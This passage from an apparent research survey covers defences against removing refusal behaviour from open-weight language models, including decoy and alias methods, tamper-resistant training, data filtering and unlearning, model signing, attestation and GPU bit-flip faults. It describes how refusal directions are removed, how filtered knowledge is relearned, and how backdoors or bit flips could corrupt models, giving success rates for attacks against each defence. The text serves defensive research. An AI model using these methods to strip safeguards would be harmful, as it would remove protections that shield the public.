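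| Model | Refusals, ordinary version | Refusals, extended version | General knowledge (MMLU), extended version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100 → 20.7 | 100 → 92.7 | 46.4 → 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1 → 15.1 | 100 → 90.9 | 65.0 → 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8 → 13.6 | 100 → 96.7 | 59.6 → 54.4 |

The attack also did more damage to the extended models, and about a tenth of the altered Llama model's answers were no longer coherent. This damage is a problem for the attacker rather than the developer, because people who use the unaltered model never encounter it. Abu Shairah and colleagues interpret the damage as a sign that refusal had become entangled with other abilities.

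These results are impressive for such a simple change, but the experiment tested only the removal of a single direction from small models. Another drawback is that the model explains the topic before refusing. When asked how to fake an email address for a phishing attack, for example, it first explains what email spoofing is. That overview is harmless enough for phishing, but a developer might not want one for every subject.

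Other researchers have tried to spread refusal over more neurons. This seems worthwhile because, as described earlier, interfering with a single neuron disabled refusals in seven open models. *NeuronGuard* (2026) fits a linear classifier in each layer to find the neurons that best predict an unsafe request. It suppresses those neurons during training so that others have to learn to refuse, and it repeats the search regularly because the important neurons change as the weights do. SafeNeuron instead freezes the safety neurons so that the remaining ones have to learn to refuse.

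Chen and colleagues found that many safety neurons also matter for helpfulness, so suppressing them could make a model less helpful. NeuronGuard therefore includes a step that adjusts the weight updates when those for safety and ordinary tasks conflict.

### Planting a decoy

Attackers usually find the refusal direction by taking a difference of means, so developers can also try to corrupt that calculation. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) added a strong, irrelevant signal that appears mainly when a request is harmful. The difference of means then points mostly at this decoy.

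Their method repurposes a few feed-forward neurons that contribute little to the model's output. Neurons in most recent models take two weighted sums of the residual stream and multiply them together, after passing one through a smooth function. The researchers set both sums to measure a, the strength of the refusal signal. The neuron then adds this to the stream:

decoy = s × βa²σ(βa) × u

Here u is a direction at right angles to refusal, s and β are constants that control the strength, and σ is the squeezing function from the section on probes. When a is strongly negative, σ is almost zero and the neuron outputs almost nothing. When a is large and positive, σ is close to 1 and the decoy grows with the square of a.

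Suppose the first number in an activation is the refusal signal and the second is the decoy. Harmful requests average (3, 0) and harmless ones (0, 0), so the difference of means is (3, 0), which points along the refusal direction. A decoy neuron with s = 2 and β = 1 adds 2 × 9 × 0.95, or about 17, to the second number for a harmful request and nothing for a harmless one. The difference of means becomes (3, 17), and its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only 3/17.3, or 0.17. Removing this direction from a pure refusal signal of (3, 0) would leave 2.9 of the original 3.

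Muhamed and colleagues prove a limit on this overlap. In its simplest form, the limit is

overlap ≤ R / (D − S)

where D is the strength of the decoy in the difference of means, S is the strength of everything else, and R is the part of S that concerns refusal. In the example this gives 3 / (17 − 3), or 0.21, slightly above the true value.

However, a small overlap does not guarantee protection. After the decoy neuron fires, the average harmful activation is (3, 17), which lies exactly along the attacker's estimated direction. Removing that direction at that point deletes the refusal signal along with the decoy. In the experiments, decoys in random directions at right angles to the refusal direction lowered attack success only from 85.1% to 72.3%.

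The researchers therefore optimised the decoy directions while keeping the rest of the model fixed. Their objective has four terms:

- refusal, which rewards the model for declining harmful requests;
- retention, which keeps its answers to harmless requests close to the original's;
- confusion, which simulates the attack on the defended model and penalises any change in the output;
- a first-token term, which rewards refusing from the first word, because a model could otherwise satisfy the other terms by agreeing and then changing course mid-sentence.

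With all four, attack success on Llama-3 8B fell to 1.8%. Without the confusion term it was 43.2%, and without the first-token term 41.8%.

The table compares the decoys with three defences that retrain the model. RepBend, like circuit breakers (explained below), reshapes the model's internal representations. The first three columns of figures give attack success as a percentage. The last column gives the percentage of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the model answered before any attack.

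| Defence on Llama-3 8B | Standard removal | Automated search for the best alteration | Worst adaptive case | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 88.7 | not reported | 94.8 |
| Circuit breakers | 1.1 | 24.0 | 75 | 95.6 |
| ReFAT | 4.4 | 85.3 | 60 | 60.4 |
| RepBend | 4.8 | 1.3 | 58 | 98.4 |
| Decoys | 1.8 | 18.0 | 65 | 91.6 |

Every defence in the table did well against the standard attack but failed on more than half of the requests when the attacker adapted to it. Against the automated search, ReFAT did hardly any better than an undefended model.

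The decoy figures also come from two versions of the method. The 65% is for a version with eight groups of decoys that respond slightly differently, and the other figures are for a version with one decoy per layer. One version may not perform equally well in every column, because when the total strength of the decoys is limited, using more of them makes each one weaker. With a limit of B, k equally strong decoys can each have a strength of at most B/√k, so four decoys are each half as strong as one. In a separate experiment, going from one group to four raised the success rate of removing one direction from 10% to 27% but lowered the success rate of removing sixteen from 5% to 2%, so a developer has to guess which attack is more likely when choosing the number of groups.

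The decoys' main advantage is speed. One optimisation run takes about two minutes on a single GPU, compared with 1 to 15 hours for the trained defences. The decoys kept the success rate of standard removal below 10% in all six model families tested. A hosting platform could plausibly add them to every uploaded model.

The attackers in these tests were not allowed to fine-tune the model and had no unprotected copy. Adapting to the decoys also made the altered model worse at conversation, where it scored 5.8 out of 10, compared with 7.9 for the original. The decoys should deter people who follow a standard recipe. They may do less to reduce the supply of altered models because, as Nanda pointed out about open models in general, one determined person can publish a working copy for everyone else.

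### Hiding the signal

Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, replaced the refusal signal with a faint random one, an "alias", and then edited the later layers to respond to the alias as they had to the original. If W is a table of weights that writes to the residual stream, the edited version is

W' = W + (A − R)ᵀRW

where R is the refusal direction and A is the alias. Take R = (1, 0) and A = (0, 0.1), and suppose the layer was about to write (3, 2). It contains 3 units of R, so the edit adds 3 × (−1, 0.1), and the layer writes (0, 2.3) instead. The obvious refusal signal has gone, but the later layers can still act on its replacement.

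Truong measured refusal with a score, not a percentage, that rises as the model refuses more. In Llama-3 8B, removing the refusal direction lowered the score from 10.0 to 5.7 without aliases and from 10.2 to 7.8 with them. In Gemma 2 9B, the score fell from 7.1 to −16.0 without aliases and from 7.2 to −1.3 with them, so the attack still partly worked. The protection also reduced the Gemma model's accuracy on school mathematics from 56% to 34% before any attack. Truong stresses that the method is useful only before a model's first release, since an attacker who has the original weights can ignore the protected ones. This limit applies to every defence in this section.

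Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, tried to make harmful and harmless requests overlap along the direction that an attacker would estimate. Their training reduces

separability = (harmful average − harmless average)² / (harmful variance + harmless variance)

with all four quantities measured along the difference of means. If the averages are 3 and 0 and both variances are 1, the separability is 9/2, or 4.5. If training brings the averages to within 1 of each other, it falls to 0.5, and the difference of means has little left to detect. At each step, the software picks out the requests that are still easiest to separate and concentrates on those.

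Destroying the distinction completely would also destroy refusal, so other terms in the objective preserve the original model's refusals and ordinary answers. The model must then encode the information about harm in a form that survives removal of the estimated direction.

On Qwen2.5 7B, the average harm score under five attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.08 with INSEP and 0.50 with no defence. The team also retrained six earlier defences on eight models and combined safety, answer quality and general knowledge into one score. Each earlier defence scored worse than no defence on at least one model.

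The researchers designed both the winning method, INSEP, and the benchmark, so others should repeat the comparison. Most of their attacks estimated the refusal direction from requests that largely overlapped with INSEP's training data, although they report that INSEP also held up against an attacker with separate requests. They did not test it against fine-tuning or against an attacker who optimises a new direction on the defended model.

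### Simulating the attack during training

Tamper-resistant training is meant to protect a model against someone who fine-tunes it on harmful examples. The best-known method is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* summarises how it works. The software fine-tunes the model on harmful examples for a few steps, as an attacker would. It then measures how much the attacked model prefers harmful answers to refusals, and adjusts the starting weights so that the same attack would achieve less. In outline, TAR looks for weights θ that minimise

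average harm after attack(θ) + λ × damage to ordinary behaviour

where the average is over many simulated attacks. The second term keeps the model's ordinary answers accurate and its activations close to the original's.

SEAM, another method in the same paper, trains the model until the gradients for harmful and ordinary tasks point in opposite directions. A task's gradient is the direction of weight change that alters the model's error on that task fastest. An attacker who later fine-tunes the model to give harmful answers therefore makes it worse at ordinary tasks.

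Circuit breakers act on the internal states that accompany harmful answers, whether or not refusal has been triggered. Coalson and Hong describe the method as steering those states towards nonsense. In principle, an attacker who removes the refusal direction would then get gibberish instead of instructions. This worked well on Llama-3 8B, as the table above shows, but less well on some other models. Muhamed and colleagues found that standard removal succeeded 77.6% of the time on a Qwen3 model with this protection and 90.7% without it. On Gemma 2, it succeeded 65.0% of the time with protection and 66.5% without. They tried only a few settings for each competing defence on these models, so better tuning might have helped.

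### Results from outside tests

Developers choose which attacks to test their defence against, and they may stop testing once the defence looks successful. Hossain and colleagues note that papers on tamper resistance often report defences that survive thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. When other researchers attacked these defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps.

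The TamperBench study tested 21 models, including five versions of Llama-3 8B with published defences, among them ReFAT, circuit breakers and TAR. Tampering made all five highly harmful. TAR did best, lowering the worst harm score by 0.12, but even before tampering the TAR model scored about 0.18 on a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary model. Some of that drop came from the model ignoring the required answer format, but most came from wrong answers.

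The team also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. None of the defences withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, published in May 2026, tested TAR and SEAM against removal of the refusal direction, an attack they were not designed to resist. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that Llama 3.1 8B answered before and after the removal.

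| Source of requests | No defence | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13 → 85 | 2 → 73 | 5 → 26 |
| AdvBench | 5 → 97 | 0 → 96 | 4 → 62 |
| HarmBench | 7 → 97 | 1 → 93 | 29 → 33 |

SEAM gave almost no protection. The paper's explanation is that a model doesn't need to learn anything harmful from fine-tuning if it already has the knowledge and only its refusals hold it back. A defence that blocks new learning then protects against the wrong thing. (Removing the knowledge itself is a different approach.)

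TAR looks better here, but its advantage is uncertain. The TAR model scored 47% on general knowledge, compared with 68% for the undefended model, so some of its resistance may come from being less capable overall. In another of the paper's experiments, which used a model of the same size and requests from the same collection, removal succeeded against TAR 83% of the time, compared with 26% here.

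The proposed remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), simulates direction removal during training. Each step finds the removal that makes harmful answers most likely, then changes the weights to make those answers less likely after the removal. A second term in the training objective preserves refusals in the unaltered model. On a small Gemma model, ART cut removal's success rate from 93% to 49%, though the model also began refusing 11% of harmless requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, it cut removal's success rate from 99% to 65% but gave no protection against fine-tuning. TAR and ART together reduced the success rate of fine-tuning from 77% to 43% and left that of removal at 67%. This was the best overall result in the comparison, but an attacker using removal would still get answers to most harmful requests.

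### How hard the attacker tries

Much of the disagreement about these defences comes from researchers' different assumptions about how much effort an attacker will make. The May study made up to 96 altered versions of each model and counted a request as answered if any version answered it. For SEAM on HarmBench, the best single version chosen in advance answered only 8% of requests, so a paper that tested one version could have reported SEAM as a success. Five versions together answered 90%, and all 96 answered 93%.

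Either way of counting can be reasonable, depending on the attacker. Someone who downloads one altered model is limited to the requests that version will answer, whereas a patient attacker with the weights can make many versions and send each request to all of them.

Hossain and colleagues tested defences against fine-tuning attacks of different strengths. When the fine-tuning was much weaker, with less training and mostly harmless examples, a carefully tuned defence called Booster cut the harm score of a Qwen3 model from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full attack, the harm score was at least 0.82 for every version of Booster and TAR they tried. Booster may still be useful to a company that lets customers fine-tune its models, since the company can limit the training and screen the examples, but it cannot impose those limits on people who have the weights.

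### What counts as a refusal

The simplest way to measure refusal is to search answers for phrases such as "I cannot". This misses refusals that are worded unusually, and it can mistake evasion or gibberish for compliance. Young cites an informal report in which keyword matching found refusals in 3% to 5% of answers, while a language model acting as judge found them in more than 33%.

Judges agree with human labels more closely than keyword matching does, but not perfectly. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, Young reports 0.37 for keyword matching, 0.61 for the judge in Young's own study, and about 0.81 for language models trained for the task.

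A judge that checks only for harmful content can rate a broken model as safe, because a broken model is harmless too. Brugere and colleagues found that several defences had excellent harm scores for this reason. One of them, latent adversarial training, trains a model to behave safely while software disturbs its activations.

| Model | Defence | Harm score (0 to 1) | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Latent adversarial training | 0.003 | Refused 86% of harmless test requests |
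| Gemma 2 2B | Refusal aliases | 0.007 | Only 17% of answers addressed the question |
| Mistral 7B | Circuit breakers | 0.011 | Only 62% of answers were coherent |

A ranking by harm alone would have put these defences first. But low harm counts in a defence's favour only if the model breaks when someone removes its refusals, because a developer has no reason to release a model that is already broken. Young describes a method with a similar aim, which lets attackers remove the refusals but makes the altered model answer most hazardous requests with false information.

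### Are newer models harder to alter?

If developers were already making refusal more robust, newer models should keep more of it after an attack. Some people who alter models say this is happening. Young's comparison of older and newer models tested the idea on five pairs from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families, most with 22 to 32 billion parameters. Each model got the same search budget, and the search had to keep the change in the first token of the answer below a fixed limit.

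After direction-based removal, the newer models' refusal rates ranged from 1 percentage point lower to 37 points higher than those of the older models. The range was wider, from 26 points lower to 34 points higher, after a method that optimises the weights without identifying a direction. Young had wrongly predicted that the newer model in every pair would keep more of its refusals under every method.

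Only the increase for OLMo under direction-based removal was clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs. The increase for Gemma came from one set of requests for malicious code, and on the public test sets the newer Gemma refused less than the older one after removal. One removal attempt left the newer Gemma refusing more than before. An auditor who tested only one pair of models with one set of requests could therefore have reached very different conclusions depending on which they chose.

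The results also depended on the measure. Keyword counts and the judge agreed on average but differed by about 7 points for individual models. Nobody has compared the judge's labels with human labels for altered models, so its accuracy on them is unknown.

Even a real increase would not show that a developer had built in a defence. The newer model may have refused more to begin with, which Young tried to account for in an exploratory comparison. A change in architecture may also have made this particular edit less effective, or later layers might compensate for the missing direction, as in the self-repair seen in lesion experiments. Young did not measure self-repair in these models. The results also apply only to the budget in the study, and a more persistent attacker might have removed the remaining refusals.

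## Can dangerous knowledge be left out instead?

Removing a model's refusals exposes only the dangerous knowledge it still has. A model that never learned any would then be willing to help but unable to, like the smallest coding model in the experiments by Carleo and colleagues.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained some on ordinary text and others on text without documents on dual-use biology, which is research that could help people prevent or cause disease.

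### Filtering the training text

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training. Filtering removes unwanted documents from the text for this stage before training starts. The team had about 410 million web documents and a smaller, more scientific set for the end of pretraining. They screened them in three steps:

1. A language model read about 15,000 papers on dual-use biology and extracted technical terms that seldom appear in general text. After further checks, 6,178 terms remained.
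2. Software searched every document for these terms and kept any document with fewer than two. About 92% of the web documents passed.
3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, examined the rest. The software removed those that the classifier rated above a low threshold.

A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms. In a test on labelled documents, the word list caught 98% of the relevant ones, but only 44% of those it flagged were relevant, so the strict version also removes many harmless biology documents. Every version of the screening used at most 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

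The table shows scores as percentages. The biology questions come from WMDP-Bio, a public test of knowledge related to biological weapons, on which guessing would score about 25%.

| Training text | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, each answer scored separately | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Word list, with classifier for the final stage | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
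| Word list only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |

The filtered models did little better than guessing when they could not compare the possible answers. On multiple-choice questions, their remaining advantage over guessing may partly come from test-taking tricks. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full test, so the team had already dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The unfiltered model also knew fairly little, so the experiment shows that filtering can prevent learning, but not that it made a dangerous model safe.

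Anthropic researchers found a smaller effect when they filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a model's pretraining data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filtering cut the model's margin over random guessing by a third on a test of harmful capabilities, while preserving its useful abilities.

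### Relearning and looking things up

An attacker can still try to add the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subjects. In a forum post about the research, O'Brien says that the filtered models' scores improved but stayed well below those of the unfiltered model. Safeguards added after training were far less durable. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly disabled circuit breakers, one such safeguard, but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

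Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a run of ten thousand steps costs only about $50 in computing. They treat this as the price of reversing the filter, which goes further than the original result, since the attack had not fully restored the knowledge. But O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could cheaply run thousands.

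They expect good training data to be harder to get. The documents and questions for the WMDP tests cost over $200,000 to produce, and genuinely dangerous material would take more expertise to assemble. That figure is only a rough guide to an attacker's costs, because it includes writing the test questions, which an attacker would not need.

Someone can also put the missing information in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for non-experts but easy for anyone who had the summary of a particular research paper. The filtered models did well when given the summary, so they could still read and use facts that filtering had removed. Filtering therefore offers less protection when a model can search the web and the information is easy to find.

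Circuit breakers covered this gap because they disrupt the model's processing of a subject wherever the information comes from. Filtering and circuit breakers together resisted attacks better than either did alone, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

### Unlearning after training

Filtering is no help to a developer who already has a trained model and cannot afford to start again. Unlearning methods try to remove the knowledge afterwards. A common one, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), fine-tunes the model to minimise, in outline,

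‖h(unwanted text) − v‖² + α‖h(other text) − h₀(other text)‖²

Here h is the model's activation at a chosen layer, h₀ is the original model's activation, v is a random pattern, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term scrambles the model's processing of the unwanted subject, while the second preserves its processing of everything else.

A model can meet this objective by stopping its later layers from using what it knows about the subject, without erasing the weights that encode it. An attacker may therefore need only to reverse the scrambling, not teach the subject again. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found evidence for this when they retrained models on medical text. The RMU model began with a much higher prediction error than the filtered models, but its error fell steeply almost at once, while the filtered models'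 error fell gradually. A model's high error just after unlearning is therefore a poor guide to how long its ignorance will last.

Locating the knowledge first may not solve this problem, because an edit can override a fact without removing it, as in the editing experiments described earlier. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, describe one method that moves unwanted knowledge from a finished model into newly added neurons, which the developer can then delete. With their own method, the developer instead chooses where the knowledge will go before the model learns it.

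The researchers reserve a few attention heads and neurons for an unwanted subject, here biology. When the training text is about biology, only the reserved weights change. When the text is clearly about something else, the software switches the reserved parts off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero to remove the biology knowledge stored there. Text that the software cannot classify updates the whole model, but in smaller experiments the unwanted knowledge still tended to collect in the reserved parts. With this method, learning other subjects takes about 6% more computation.

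In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) add active suppression to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they take one step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents that the filter removed. The table shows, for this and other methods, how many millions of tokens of fine-tuning a model needed to match one trained on the unfiltered data at predicting text on the missing subject.

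| Method | Biology, 254 million parameters (Shilov and colleagues) | Medicine, 1 billion parameters (Glarou and Jaggi) |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning (RMU) | 13 | not tested |
| Filtering documents | 85–92 | 0.10 |
| Filtering, then RMU | not tested | 0.15 |
| Filtering individual tokens | not tested | 0.23 |
| Reserved parts, deleted after training | 92 | not tested |
| Filtering with suppression | not tested | 2.09 |

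The experiments used different training text and subjects, so figures are comparable only within a column. In the biology experiment, filtering lasted about seven times as long as unlearning. In Rathi and Radford's experiment on medicine, which used a model with 1.8 billion parameters, filtering documents lasted only 1.5 times as long as RMU. Suppression lasted 20 times as long as filtering alone, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 1.5 million words, which an attacker could easily collect for a subject as well documented as medicine.

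Filtering individual tokens did better than filtering whole documents in both medical experiments. Token filtering hides medical words and phrases wherever they occur and keeps the rest of the document. To label examples, Rathi and Radford picked out sparse autoencoder features whose descriptions concerned medicine and marked the tokens that activated them. They then trained a small classifier on these examples to screen the full collection. A tool from interpretability research thus helped keep knowledge out of a model, which removed the need to find it there later.

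### Results at larger scale

Several studies from 2026 found that filtering has more effect on larger models. Token filtering left Rathi and Radford's largest model with about as much medical knowledge as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the equivalent was about one thirtieth. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that small models mostly learn general patterns of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models learn more about specific subjects.

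Maiwald and colleagues found the same trend in models trained on protein sequences instead of words. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. The larger models lost more of their ability to predict the properties of viral proteins, but almost none of their ability with other proteins. However, fine-tuning the largest model on the missing sequences restored its performance, using at most about $80 of computing.

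It is less clear whether larger models also take longer to relearn what they missed. The share of the original training needed for relearning grew with size in the protein models but shrank in Rathi and Radford's language models. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models needed slightly fewer tokens as they grew, though the models with suppression needed more. All these language models are smaller than the ones in *Deep Ignorance*, which are far smaller than the leading open-weight models.

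Roland and colleagues also trained models with removable modules, one for each restricted subject, so that a company could give trusted users a version with more modules switched on. When half of the training text had no subject labels, filtering worked badly because it missed the unlabelled documents. The filtered model knew as much about the restricted subjects as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training, while the modular model with its modules removed knew as much as one 60% of the way through. Anthropic, which supported the research, has not used the method in any Claude model and warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate.

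### Where filtering falls short

The best-known failure of filtering is gpt-oss, the open-weight model OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI reused the filters it had built for GPT-4o and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. But in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) found no clear drop in biological ability compared with o4-mini, whose training data had not been reduced in the same way. Casper and colleagues count this as an ineffective use of filtering and note that developers seldom publish enough detail to explain differences in results. Filtering may have failed here because halving a dataset leaves many documents containing the same facts, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove all such documents.

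Hacking is a harder case than biology because defenders need to find the same flaws as attackers. Removing everything about software vulnerabilities would make a model worse at repairing them, and programming ability is a large part of what customers pay for. O'Brien wants to test whether filtering can remove offensive skills without harming ordinary software engineering, and notes that biology also seemed difficult beforehand. Casper and colleagues treat the question as open.

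A commenter on O'Brien's post objected more generally that a sufficiently capable model could work out the missing knowledge from ordinary physics, chemistry and news reports, but conceded that the models of the time were poor at this. The concern is more serious now that AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics, although practical laboratory knowledge may be harder to deduce than a proof. None of the filtering experiments used a model strong enough to settle the question.

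Filtering also works less well against propensities, such as a tendency to produce insults or go along with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found them not consistently better than unfiltered models at resisting fine-tuning. They suspect this is because a propensity doesn't require precise knowledge. A model needs the relevant facts to produce a technical procedure, but it can assemble an insult from everyday words.

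### Teaching safety during pretraining

Refusal is also a propensity, so a developer who wants it to last may have to teach it during pretraining instead of relying on what is left out. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, tested which ways of doing this survive removal of the refusal direction. They used versions of a model with 1.7 billion parameters whose pretraining combined up to four measures:

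- keeping only text that classifiers rated as safe;
- rewriting unsafe passages as educational or cautionary ones;
- adding tags that mark text as harmful or safe;
- including conversations in which a harmful request meets a refusal.

Each version received 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests before and after the removal. The version with filtering alone lost many of its refusals. So did the version that added only rewritten passages, although it had refused more harmful requests than any other version beforehand. Adding either tags or refusals to the rewritten text made the model more resistant, and the version with all four measures changed least.

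Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that training on refusals alone is fragile, but they did not test it alone, since every model they trained on refusals also had filtering and rewriting. The attack also seems to have been weak. It had no effect on the Qwen3 model they tested, although removal worked well on the one Muhamed and colleagues used. A stronger attack might also have defeated the version that combined all three methods.

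The timing of such measures also matters. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that models were safest in ordinary use when the measures began partway through pretraining. Starting at the beginning worked best when a safety-focused search was used to choose the model's output. But that search runs outside the model, so it offers little protection once the weights are public.

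## How can altered models be kept out or recognised?

None of the training methods described so far reliably stops a determined person from altering a downloaded model. Defences outside the model let users reject a copy that someone has changed, help companies keep unreleased weights secret, and help auditors find signs of tampering. Most of them protect people who want an unaltered model, so they do little to stop someone from removing a model's refusals for their own use.

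### Signing a model file

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length, called a hash. A common function, SHA-256, produces a 256-bit hash. Changing a single weight in a model file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A user who knows the correct hash can therefore check a downloaded copy by computing its hash and comparing the two.

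This only works if the published hash is genuine. Someone who can replace a model on a website can often replace the hash beside it too. A digital signature deals with this problem, because only the holder of a private key can create it, while anyone with the matching public key can check it. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard for signing models:

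1. The developer's software computes a hash for every file in the model, including the weights, the settings and the files that convert text into tokens.
2. It lists the hashes and signs the whole list with the developer's private key.
3. The user's software hashes the downloaded files, compares the results with the list and checks the signature with the public key.

Checking the smaller files matters too. For example, the outdated formatting file that spoiled one set of Fafuła's results would not have matched the hash on a signed list from the original developer.

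A valid signature proves that a model has not changed since somebody signed it, but not that the model was sound when it was signed. If an attacker had corrupted the training data, the developer would unknowingly sign a model with a backdoor, and every later signature check would succeed. Someone who plants a false fact in a model can also sign the result with their own key. The standard accepts self-issued certificates, so a valid signature from an unknown person provides very little assurance.

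Developers also need to know if someone else is signing models in their name. PyPI's *Model Signing*, the download page for the standard's software, explains that signing events can be recorded in a public log where people can add entries but can't change old ones. A developer that watches the log might notice a signature it did not make.

Signatures are less convenient for the compressed models that many people run at home. Compression changes the weights, so the original signature no longer matches, even if the person who compressed the model was honest. That person has to sign the new version, and users have to decide whether to trust them.

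Signing is becoming more common. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the standard, says NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting it. Maruseac and colleagues want later versions to record details such as the sources of the training data. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, similarly aims to make such records tamper-proof. These records would help a user investigate a model's history, but a signed statement about training data can still be false.

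### Secret weights and attestation

A company that keeps its weights secret has to protect them from theft and from its own staff. Reese and colleagues warn that insiders can insert triggers, corrupt datasets or steal weights more easily than outsiders, because they have legitimate access. A company can encrypt the stored weights, limit who can read them and require two people to approve any change to the model that customers use. It can also set its servers to load only models with a valid signature.

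The size of the weights gives some protection against theft. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. If the company limits outgoing data to one megabyte per second, copying the weights over the network would take about 39 hours, which gives security staff time to notice. The limit does not help against an insider who can copy the weights onto a drive and carry it out. Companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security, so outsiders can't easily judge how well it works.

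Customers have a different problem, because they cannot compute the hash of a model that runs on someone else's machine. A host could advertise a well-known open-weight model but run an altered version. Attestation is a way for the host to prove which model it has loaded:

1. The customer sends the host a new random number.
2. Protected hardware in the host's machine records the hash of the software that starts up, and that software records the hash of the weights as it loads them.
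3. The hardware signs both hashes and the random number, using a key that its manufacturer installed.
4. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with published ones.

The random number stops the host from reusing an old answer. The customer must check the software as well as the weights, since a host could load the original weights and then subtract a direction from the activations while the model runs.

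Like signing, attestation identifies the model but does not show that it is safe. The customer also has to trust the hardware manufacturer. The hash describes the weights as they were loaded, so it will not reveal later changes in memory.

### One flipped bit

Computer memory stores each weight as a row of bits, and a fault can flip a bit between 0 and 1, which is the smallest possible physical damage to a model. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) showed in *GPUHammer* that an attacker can cause such faults in the memory of a widely used NVIDIA GPU. They tested the effect on five image classifiers. The table shows the percentage of images that the classifiers labelled correctly.

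| Bit changed in one weight | ResNet50 | Average of five classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.26 | 71.26 |
| Highest bit of the exponent | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Lowest bit of the fraction | 80.24 | 71.24 |

With 1,000 possible labels, random guessing would score about 0.1%, so one bit was enough to destroy ResNet50's ability to classify. Another bit made almost no difference. These are the worst results from 50 attempts per classifier, each on a different weight, with error correction off.

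The reason for the contrast is the way computers store fractions. The classifiers used a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, five for an exponent e and ten for a fraction m. For ordinary values, the weight is

weight = ± 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024)

A weight of about 0.05 has e = 10 and m = 614. The exponent e is 01010 in binary, and changing its first bit gives 11010, or 26. Raising the exponent by 16 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, to 3,276. Changing the last bit of m gives 615, which moves the weight only from 0.04999 to 0.05002. Most weights in a trained network are small, so a value in the thousands can outweigh all the other terms in the sums that use it, and later layers then pass the error on.

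This damage wrecks the whole classifier instead of removing one capacity, so it would suit sabotage much better than removing refusals. Lin and colleagues cite earlier researchers who planted backdoors by flipping selected bits, which suggests that more precise faults could be selective. Lin's team did not test language models, and it induced no faults in the two other kinds of GPU it tried.

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that can reveal a fault. Suppose there are four data bits, numbered 1 to 4, and three check bits. Check A records whether bits 1, 2 and 4 contain an odd number of ones. Check B does the same for bits 1, 3 and 4, and check C for bits 2, 3 and 4. If bit 3 flips, checks B and C no longer match, but A still does. Only bit 3 belongs to B and C but not A, so the memory can identify the flipped bit and correct it.

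Two errors can defeat this scheme. If bits 3 and 4 both flip, the changes cancel out in B and C, and only A fails to match. The memory then wrongly identifies check A itself as the faulty bit and leaves both errors in place. Real systems add another check that lets them detect two errors, though not correct them. Three or more errors can still go undetected or be corrected wrongly.

On the GPU that Lin and colleagues tested, error correction fixed single faults and would have stopped their attack, but it was off by default. Turning it on used 6.5% of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3–10%, which seems acceptable for a company whose customers depend on the answers. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* notes that some GPUs do not offer error correction. Assigning a whole GPU to one customer also blocks the attack as tested.

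Error correction may no longer be enough, so operators need another way to detect damage. In August 2026, OSG, a consortium that provides computing for scientists, circulated a warning about a newer attack that can overwhelm error correction by causing several faults at once (OSG, 2026).

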